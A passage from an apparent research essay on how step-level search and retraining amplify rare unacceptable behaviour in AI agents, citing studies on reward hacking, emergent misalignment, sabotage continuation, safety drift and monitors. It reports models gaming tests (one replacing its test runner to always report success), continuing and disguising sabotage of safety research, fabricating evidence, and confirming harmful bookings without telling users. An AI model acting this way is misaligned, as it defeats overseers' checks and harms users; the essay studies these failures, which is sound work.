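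However, the losing runs have already acted by the time the evaluator chooses. Selecting at each step avoids this, so developers face a trade-off between protecting the environment from rejected steps and limiting the drift of the selected ones.

### The same effect in rare-event simulation

Statisticians have deliberately used this effect since the 1950s. Engineers and physicists often need the probability of an event that is too rare to simulate directly, such as the failure of a reliable machine. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), researchers developed two main families of methods for this. One is importance sampling, which the Alignment Research Center also tried on small language models. The other is *importance splitting*, which breaks the rare event into a series of likelier ones, each conditional on the one before:

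P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all earlier ones)

*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes the procedure. The program starts many simulated paths and keeps those that reach the first stage. It makes several copies of each survivor, continues each copy independently, and again keeps those that reach the next stage. At the end, it divides the number of surviving paths by the number of starting paths and by the number of copies made per survivor at each stage.

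In the office example, a statistician could start with 1,000 paths and treat each aggressive step as a stage. About 250 paths survive the first step. Four copies of each bring the number back to 1,000, and the process repeats. After 20 stages and 20,000 simulated steps, about 250 paths consist entirely of aggressive steps. The estimated probability of such a path is 250 / (1,000 × 4¹⁹), or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is correct. With direct simulation, the statistician would need more than a trillion paths to expect one like this.

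A step-level search follows nearly the same procedure as importance splitting but keeps only one path at each stage. At the end, the statistician divides by the number of copies to recover the small true probability, while the search carries out the path it found. Importance splitting needs a score that rises as a path approaches the rare event, so a search makes rare patterns more common only if its evaluator rewards them along the way.

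Testers can use the method too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on an adaptive version, which sets each threshold from the scores of the current samples, discards the samples below it, copies the rest and then varies the copies. Developers who worry about a particular pattern could split on it to find out how rare it is and to obtain examples.

### The objection to repeated quantilizing

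People who work on quantilizers have long known about this problem. In one forum discussion, a commenter says the classic problem with quantilizers is that a policy can be unlikely as a whole even if each of its actions is likely. The forum participant who accepted quantilizing for a slightly "lucky" imitation of a person likewise worries much less about quantilizing once over a long-term policy than about quantilizing at each step.

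The commenter adds that the problem would disappear if the space of policies split exactly into independent parts, but suspects that such cases are rare. The post's author agrees that an exact split may be hard to find, and hopes to prove that some approximate splits change the guarantee only slightly. If the change is larger, the author suggests using the approximate split to find promising policies, then rejecting some at random so that the rest follow the correct distribution. The author had not yet worked on either idea.

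Quantilizing over whole policies has a difficulty of its own, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe. They study agents that observe a false reward in some states. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and Everitt and colleagues measure how much true reward per step the agent loses compared with an agent that knows the truth. If c is the fraction of false states, and high rewards are common enough, the loss is at most

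1 − (1 − √c)²

With one false state in 1,000, this is about 0.06.

In most tasks an agent cannot collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose a policy rather than a state. Picking at random among the highest-scoring policies does not help much, because there may be countless ways to reach the shower and leave it again. These policies all score highly because of the same false reading, and they can outnumber the policies whose high scores are correct. When they do, p is already large, and the linear limit of M × p gives no protection.

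Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to get their reward from different states. They choose groups of states that do not overlap, each linked to one policy. Every state in a group of k states must contribute at least δ/k to its policy's average observed reward, where a state's contribution is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the reward it observes there. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy linked to it. If a fraction c of these states is false, the loss is at most

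1 − δ(1 − c)

This is a weak guarantee. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states can meet the requirement only with a δ close to zero. With δ = 0.05 and c = 10%, the loss could reach 0.955 out of a possible 1. Everitt and colleagues call the procedure unsuitable for practical use, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy and then solve a hard selection problem.

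They did test quantilizing on a small grid with one false tile and one, two or four tiles that gave a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, an ordinary reinforcement learner received a true reward of about 0.01 with either one or four good tiles. A quantilizer with δ = 0.2 received 0.38 with one good tile and 0.74 with four, although its results varied widely between runs. The agents could stay on any tile, so the test supports quantilizing in the easy case but does not test the multi-step version.

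### Similar actions, different states

Selecting among proposals at each step can look harmless because each choice is close to what the proposer would do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares this closeness in individual choices with a stricter kind, closeness in the states a system visits. It measures the stricter kind with the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later visits.

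One of their tests uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy trained on it can become a little more likely to give slightly less insulin each time, while keeping its action probabilities close to the original policy's. The patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range, into states that the original policy rarely visits.

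Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on the difference in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In their counterexample, a policy in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. If that chance is 1% per step for the original policy and 2% for the new one, the KL divergence between their choices in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the new policy spends about a third less time in the good state and a third more in the bad one. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a correspondingly longer horizon, the divergence per step is ten times smaller, but the shift in time is the same. The penalty fails because it depends on the average difference per step, which can be tiny even when the total over the task is not.

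For occupancy measures there is a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward in the states and actions of the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the average probability ratio minus one, taken over the new policy's visits, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If every reward is in standard deviations under the base policy, then

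gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty in four environments and with a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. A policy trained without a penalty learned to park a car on the highway's entrance ramp, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the cars behind it waiting. The proxy in the pandemic simulation ignored the political cost of some decisions. In the grid, a robot meant to water tomatoes could instead stand in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs,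 using the best version of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
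| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, however, policies with a penalty on action probabilities did barely better than the base policy or no better, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement for glucose and some of it for the pandemic. In the traffic simulation, the two penalties differed little. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have, so a developer may not match these results.

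When a language model writes one answer to a prompt, closeness in action probabilities and closeness in occupancy measures coincide, because the state is all the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the occupancy measures equals the sum of the divergences at each token, with later tokens discounted. This may be why penalties on action probabilities work reasonably well in ordinary language-model training. When an agent uses tools, its environment can respond unpredictably, and several routes can lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of closeness to differ for such agents.

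### Limits on the whole trajectory and what they cost

The obvious reply to the objection is to limit how much the probabilities of whole trajectories can change, instead of limiting the change at each step. Two systems that give similar probabilities to whole trajectories must also visit similar states, so this limit covers both the drift in the glucose example and the run of rejected claims.

A developer who wants to select at every step can divide a fixed limit among the steps. Suppose the probability ratio of the whole trajectory must not exceed 16. If a quantilizer makes all 20 choices, the ratio at each step can be at most the twentieth root of 16, or about 1.15, so the quantilizer can discard only the worst 13% of the distribution at each step. Alternatively, the system can choose among 16 candidates at a single step fixed in advance and accept the first proposal at the other 19. Choosing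 among 16 candidates at two steps has the same limit as choosing among 256 finished runs, and at three steps the same as 4,096. Selecting at so few steps could suit a task with only one or two difficult decisions, but it gives up most of the advantage of searching at every step.

Choosing among finished runs keeps more of that advantage when copies of the environment are available. In the OSWorld tests described earlier, choosing among finished runs raised success by about seven percentage points, and choosing at each step raised it by about two. The comparison is rough because the two methods were tested with different agents and judges, but there is no sign in it that the safer method is less effective.

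Even when the system selects among finished runs, the formula for occupancy measures does not automatically guarantee a gain in true reward. Choosing the best of 16 runs can produce a chi-squared divergence of up to 7.3. At that divergence, with a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and true reward, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 1.6 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain.

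Penalizing occupancy directly is harder still. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a complex system exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio. This requires many runs of both policies and has to continue throughout training. A search on a new task doesn't have those runs. The guarantee can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the formula doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy.

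In some tasks, no strength of penalty works. Suppose an agent maximizes its observed reward minus λ times its divergence from a safe policy. The safe policy earns 10. A better policy earns 12 with a divergence of 1, and a policy that exploits the reward earns 20 with a divergence of 3. The agent prefers the better policy to the safe one only if λ is below 2, but prefers it to the exploit only if λ is above 4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this conflict in several gridworlds, with ten training runs in each, and often found no λ that met both conditions. The penalty works when exploits diverge much more from normal behavior than real improvements do. If the exploit in the example had a divergence of 6, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

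## How selected steps change the proposer

The limits on a single decision and on a whole task both depend on ε, the rate at which the proposer writes unacceptable steps. A search can raise that rate in two ways. Within a task, the proposer reads the steps the evaluator has already selected, which influence what it writes next. Between tasks, developers may train the proposer on the results of the search, so the distribution of selected steps becomes the next base distribution.

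### Continuing an unusual history

Suppose the evaluator in the office task picks a step that the proposer writes only once in 1,000 draws. The proposer must then work from a history it would rarely have produced by itself. It may continue in the same direction or correct course, and the outcome of the task can depend heavily on which it does.

In the earlier example, one in four proposals was to reject a doubtful claim at once, regardless of earlier steps. With four candidates per step, the chance of 20 rejections in a row was 0.05%. If each rejection instead raises the proposer's rate of proposing rejection by 2.5 percentage points, the chance is about 10%. With 16 candidates per step, the chance of 20 rejections in a row was 82%, but it drops to about 8% if the proposer grows more careful and each rejection lowers the rate by one percentage point.

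Researchers first studied this problem within single answers. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. When someone supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, models that would normally refuse often completed it. Training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals made models more robust. A step-level search could create the same situation without an attacker, because the evaluator can pick an opening that the proposer rarely writes.

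Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that ordinary mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

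The models became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history was error-free, but errors still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to write likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. In this mode, the Qwen3 models' accuracy remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for success rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. It may also have helped that the system deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and that their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. For models without this mode, deleting the earlier turns helped,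 while asking the models to check their answers only partly fixed the problem.

This result is encouraging because many current agents reason before they act, but it may not extend to misconduct. A model that gets a total wrong by mistake can correct it at the next turn, whereas an agent that has altered an expense claim has to deal with the altered claim in every later step and may have something to conceal.

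### Tests of continued misconduct

UK AISI tested whether models continue misconduct that is already under way. Four Claude models worked as research agents in the setting of an AI company. In one test, none of them sabotaged safety research when given opportunities to do so. In the other, each model started from a record in which earlier steps had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none.

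The history clearly affected Mythos Preview, although in most cases the model did not actively continue the sabotage. When it did, it often tried to disguise what it was doing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. UK AISI cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have behaved differently because they recognized the test.

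A search could turn a low rate of continuation into a high one. If 7% of single proposals continued the misconduct, at least one of 16 candidates would do so at 69% of steps, and an evaluator that favored such candidates would pick one at each of those steps. This calculation is only an illustration, because UK AISI measured the share of cases in which a model continued, not the share of proposals. Rates can also be much higher, like the 45% Anthropic measured for Mythos 5 in the experiment described earlier.

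The linear limit on the chance that a task contains any unacceptable step still applies despite this effect, because ε only has to hold until the first such step. The effect increases the number of unacceptable steps that follow. If the first one is equally likely to occur at any of the 20 steps, an average of 9.5 steps remain. With a 69% chance of misconduct at each, about 6.5 of those will also be unacceptable. The office would see no more bad tasks than before, but each would contain seven or eight altered claims on average instead of one.

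Acceptable but unusual steps are a problem for the linear limit because they may raise ε before anything unacceptable has happened. A developer therefore has to measure ε in histories the search produced, because tests of the proposer alone will contain few such histories.

### When search results become training data

Selection also changes the proposer through training. *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which this training is optional. Without it, a tree search guides a fixed language model. With it, the model learns to imitate the trajectories that the search found, and the networks that score the candidates learn from the same trajectories. A new search then uses the improved model and scoring networks, and the cycle repeats, as in AlphaZero's training.

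Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, add a component that generates new practice problems. For each problem, the system keeps the trajectory that its evaluators score highest and trains the proposer on it. The system raised the accuracy of 70-billion-parameter language models from 57.8% to 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 20.7% to 51.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. The models are now out of date, but gains this large explain why developers would want to train on search results.

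Suppose that the search is best-of-N over complete answers and that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Let P₀ be the original base distribution and P₁ the distribution after one round. For any set A of outputs, the limit for best-of-N gives

P₁(A) ≤ N × P₀(A)

In the second round, the search draws its candidates from P₁, so

P₂(A) ≤ N × P₁(A) ≤ N² × P₀(A)

After k rounds, the probability ratio to the original proposer can therefore reach

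Nᵏ

If the evaluator ranks outputs the same way in every round and there are no ties, k rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to a single best-of-Nᵏ choice from the original proposer. To see why, let F be the probability that one draw from the original proposer scores no higher than a given output. After one round that probability is Fᴺ. After two rounds it is (Fᴺ)ᴺ, the same as for a single choice among N² candidates from the original proposer.

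The table shows how an output that the original proposer writes once in a million draws can become common with 16 candidates per round, if the evaluator always ranks it first.

| Rounds | Equivalent number of candidates in one choice | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

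Five rounds use only 80 candidates per problem, while the equivalent single choice would need more than a million. Training stores the effect of each round in the proposer, which saves this computation and removes the practical barrier that kept a modest search close to the base distribution. Four rounds can produce a KL divergence of up to 10.1 nats, slightly more than the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment. If the developer then uses best-of-16 with the retrained proposer, the limit on how much a pattern's probability can grow rises by another factor of 16. With step-level selection, the probability can grow much faster, because each round can multiply it by as much as Nᵀ.

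Some people see this kind of loop as a possible route to safe and capable systems. In a forum discussion about quantilizers, one participant suggested repeatedly training a model on its own outputs so that its idea of good research gradually improves. The model might then never jump from imitating a person to imitating a deceptive AI. Another participant found this only slightly reassuring, because a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous model. The table illustrates that worry with numbers, since no single round multiplies the probability by more than 16.

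Real training can leave an output less likely or more likely than this calculation suggests. With 10,000 problems and 16 candidates each, the first round draws 160,000 proposals, so an output with a probability of one in a million has only about a 15% chance of appearing. If it never appears, the proposer has no example of it to imitate. But a network also generalizes from its examples, so outputs that the search never selected may become more likely. Nᵏ is then no longer a strict limit, and only experiments can show how far the network generalizes.

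### How far learned reward hacking spreads

The best evidence comes from research on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. These experiments trained models with reinforcement learning rather than training them to imitate outputs selected by search, but both methods make a model more likely to write what the scorer has rewarded.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with tests that a program could trick, for example by exiting before the tests ran. The models learned about the tricks from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents in their earlier training. Those that took up this reward hacking also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, where they pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety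 research and cooperated with malicious people. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reported a reproduction with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat in most training runs with hints in the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did so with synthetic documents alone.

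Other misconduct appeared much less consistently. In one test, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. One Olmo model with seven billion parameters did this in 65% of runs, but it misbehaved in between 2.5% and 5.5% of runs on the other three tests. A comparison model trained the same way but without the opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so reward hacking may not explain the whole increase.

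Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no such spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many kinds of coding tasks without telling them how to cheat, but both models found ways. When GPT-OSS could not alter or anticipate the tests, it replaced the program that ran them with one that always reported success. The cheating partly carried over to new tasks, including a chess game that the models could win by cheating. But training made no clear difference on six tests of wider misconduct from Anthropic's paper. Misconduct scores were close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before training.

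Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to maximize reward or a malicious character. In an unfamiliar environment, the models often tried one exploit and then gave up. Both models did become broadly misaligned after direct training on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the absence of synthetic documents made a difference, because such documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a bad character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

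A later experiment did find a clear spread from cheating to other misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. The model learned to cheat almost every time, and its average score on tests of deception, blackmail and other misconduct rose at the same time. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

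The amount of spread therefore seems to depend on the model, what it already associates with cheating, and how it learns the tricks. Premise 1 of the confinement argument can fail even without spread, because a proposer that almost never cheated before training may cheat almost every time afterwards. Most of its candidates would then exploit the tests even before selection.

### Which mitigations worked

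According to Yudelson and Ivanov, three measures worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing reward hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns the exploit, but it does not learn to see itself as an AI that breaks the rules.

Jose and Stastny confirmed that two of these measures help. Training on a repaired version of the tasks produced neither cheating nor the increase in misconduct. With inoculation prompts, the model learned to cheat but scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. In a search, such a proposer would still offer candidates that cheat, so inoculation limits how far the misconduct spreads but does not restore the original ε. The evidence for inoculation is also mixed, since in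 one experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the highest rates of misconduct on two tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke more favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. A proposer's statements about a kind of conduct are therefore a poor predictor of how further training will change the proposer.

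Preventing the exploits takes continual work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during the training run, although they had audited the tasks beforehand. One coding environment revealed the names of hidden tests, and another contained the correct solution in its version history. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a separate agent looked for exploits and the developers fixed them, repeating the process until the agent found no more. This removes the weaknesses that one agent can find, but a proposer that improves with every round may find others.

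### Freezing the proposer or retraining it on safety

A developer can avoid the factor of Nᵏ by leaving the proposer unchanged. The search still helps, as it did with the fixed models in the web and office tests described earlier, but the developer gives up the gains from training on search results and must run a full search on every task. The first effect also remains, because a frozen proposer still reads the steps that the evaluator has picked. The protection lasts only until the developer replaces the proposer with a newer model, which may have been trained on transcripts of the old search.

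The alternative is to repeat safety training after every round. If a round of best-of-16 makes unacceptable outputs up to 16 times as likely, safety training has to make them up to 16 times less likely to keep ε where it was. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty, a 16-fold reduction requires a reward gap of about 2.8β between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. This is mathematically possible, but the training has to cover the behavior that search made more common, in the situations where it occurs.

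*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar repair. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. But when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code training, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That rate is still low, and the repair had removed most of the problem, but at that rate best-of-16 could return a misaligned answer up to 6.4% of the time.

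Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training worked less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions but to 22.3% of questions in a code-like format. Inoculation, which trains a model under a prompt that asks for the bad behavior, left similar triggers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under such a prompt. When the same prompt appeared later, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though the model had generated its own training examples. The figure was 21.6% when the examples came from another model.

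Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial datasets and did not train on search results, so the rates in a real system could be very different. But their finding is particularly relevant to a search that retrains its proposer, because after safety training the proposer returns to the same kinds of task, with the same instructions and format, in which it learned the misconduct. A developer who checks it only with ordinary questions would leave out the conditions most likely to bring the misconduct back. The developer has to check it with the search's own prompts and histories, and repeat the check after every round.

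## Harm that no single step contains

Reading a file of credentials is acceptable if the task calls for it, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads the credentials and then sends an email may have leaked them. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses this example to define safety drift, in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the sequence as a whole breaks a safety rule.

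Premise 4 of the confinement argument is that if every step is acceptable, so is the outcome. Safety drift is a counterexample, and it can happen without rare proposals or repeated selection. The proposer may often write each of two steps for good reasons, and an inspector who looked at either one alone would let it pass, even though together they lead to an unacceptable outcome.

### What the inspector of a step can see

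Whether the email is acceptable depends on how much the inspector knows. An inspector can judge a step by itself, with its history, or as part of a plan that includes later steps.

| Judgment | Reading the credentials | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| With its history | Acceptable | Unacceptable if it contains the credentials |
| As part of a plan | Unacceptable if the plan is to email them | Unacceptable if it contains the credentials |

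An inspector who knows the history would stop the leak at the email. Like the stricter definition of "acceptable" discussed earlier, this preserves premise 4 but requires a stronger version of premise 1. Safety training must have made that email rare after that history, even though the proposer routinely writes similar emails.

Other harms have no step that completes them. In the run of rejected claims described earlier, nobody can say which rejection makes the pattern unfair. An inspector who saw the plan to reject every doubtful claim could object before the first rejection, but an agent that chooses one step at a time may never write down such a plan.

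### Drift in simulated tasks

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and recorded 357 complete runs. At each step, they tracked the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. A run counted as a violation if the agent took an irreversible action over the network after accessing sensitive data. This happened in all research and communication runs, 80% of data-handling runs, and only 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging runs.

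The high rates are probably overestimates. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as a violator, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge.

They then compared several monitors on 72 of the traces. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces. Giving it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%, so the added history mostly made it flag more traces, whether or not they were safe. Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor estimates how likely a violation is within the next few steps, given the agent's current risk level and the type of task. It caught 94.7% of violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe traces.

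Much of this advantage may come from knowing the type of task. In the full set of traces, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without examining any steps, would catch about 97% of violations and raise false alarms on about 12% of safe traces. The monitor also tracks the same quantities that define a violation, whereas the language model had to use its own idea of a violation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inspecting steps one at a time works badly than that a monitor can tell harmful from harmless runs of the same task.

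### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberate harm, whereas the leak in SafetyDrift is unintended. The user divides a harmful task into steps that look like ordinary debugging, maintenance or testing. The benchmark contains 2,653 such tasks, with goals that include stealing data, deleting files and installing a back door. A language model read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had done the harm.

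When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran models from other companies, the attacks succeeded between 20.4% and 82.9% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate also depended on the agent program. Kimi-K2 did the harm in 24.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The newer Kimi-K2.5 did it more often in Claude Code (78.3%) than in OpenClaw (50.0%). A developer therefore can't assume that a proposer's dispositions measured in one program will hold in another.

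Feng and colleagues also ran the text of the tasks through guard models, small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step. Even when given all the steps joined together, the best guard flagged only 27.0%.

Some of the harm in this benchmark is contained in a single step. One of its ten attack strategies states the harmful goal openly, and in a test of one model in three agent programs, 23% to 34% of runs counted as harmful after the first step and 43% to 64% by the end. Only the increase bears on premise 4.

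### Facts on separate screens

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, in which the user's goal is legitimate and every screen is harmless by itself. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page has a warning against the booking, so the agent has to put the two facts together.

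The benchmark has 600 tasks of this kind, each in five versions. In one version, the hazard appears only on the screens. In another, the water is at 32 °C and the task is harmless. The other three state the hazard in a single sentence from the user, from the colleague's email, or from the user quoting the colleague. The booking site's server records what the agent confirmed, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

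When only the screens revealed the hazard, the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models confirmed the harmful booking in 70.9–91.6% of runs without writing out their reasoning first, and in 17.5–51.9% when they did write it out. The same models completed 91.8–99.6% of the matching harmless tasks, so they were competent at the task. When the user stated the hazard, the rate of harmful bookings dropped to 1.1–22.0%.

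Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in five configurations, confirmed the harmful booking at most 3.6% of the time. But three of these configurations completed only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless twins, so they avoided some harm simply by not finishing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed no harmful bookings and completed 78.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can connect the facts and still be useful.

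### A disposition that the screen does not trigger

A model that declines the booking when the user mentions the hazard has the disposition that safety training was supposed to produce. It fails to apply it when the same facts are on two screens. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Zhou and colleagues measured how the harmful rate changed with the source of the warning:

| Where the hazard is stated | Without thinking | With thinking |
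|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email, on the screen | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the instruction, as a quotation from the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| In the instruction, in the user's words | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The colleague's sentence was far more effective in the instruction than on the screen. It made little difference whether the user or the colleague said it. A safety test that names the hazard in the prompt would therefore make this model look much safer than it is in ordinary work.

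In at least 99.3% of the relevant runs, the agents had opened the page with the decisive fact about the person. With thinking enabled, they often understood that fact too. In 81–87% of the harmful runs of a later DeepSeek build, the model wrote down the conflict but confirmed the booking anyway, usually without telling the user about it.

Part of the problem is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash generally makes poor use of facts from earlier screens, even when safety isn't involved. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on the screen, the model exceeded the spending limits in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking. It exceeded the matching safety limits in 82.3% and 52.6% of runs, so safety training has only partly made up for the weakness.

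None of these three benchmarks used an evaluator to choose among several candidates. Their results show that premise 4 can fail even for an agent that carries out the first action it proposes. Adding a search could make the result better or worse, depending on the evaluator. An evaluator that rewards completed bookings would favor a harmful candidate, while one that detects the hazard would avoid it.

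### How Cicero's planning stayed close to human play

A search can also combine acceptable steps in a way that breaks an agreement. Meta's Cicero (2022) is a well-documented case because its developers tried to keep both its moves and its messages close to acceptable human behavior. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, with nothing binding them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% in 40 online games against people, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

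Cicero's planning method, piKL, starts from an anchor policy, a network trained to predict what people would do. Each player in the plan seeks a policy that maximizes

expected value − λ × KL divergence from the anchor policy

If the other players' policies are fixed, the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty gives a player's best policy, with the anchor policy as the old distribution, expected value as the reward and λ in place of β. Because each player's best policy depends on the others', piKL repeatedly recalculates all the policies and averages the results.

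Suppose people choose one move 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare move has a 0.01 higher expected value. With λ = 0.1, its probability rises only to 1.1%. With λ = 0.001, it rises to 99.6%.

This kind of planning can improve play without making it less human. In tests of Diplomacy without negotiation, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor policy and scored much higher. Models trained only to imitate people often play worse than those people, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), so planning has room to help. These results support the confinement argument for single moves.

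For its own moves, however, Cicero used a weaker constraint than for its predictions of other players. It chose the single action with the highest value of

expected value + λ × ln(anchor probability)

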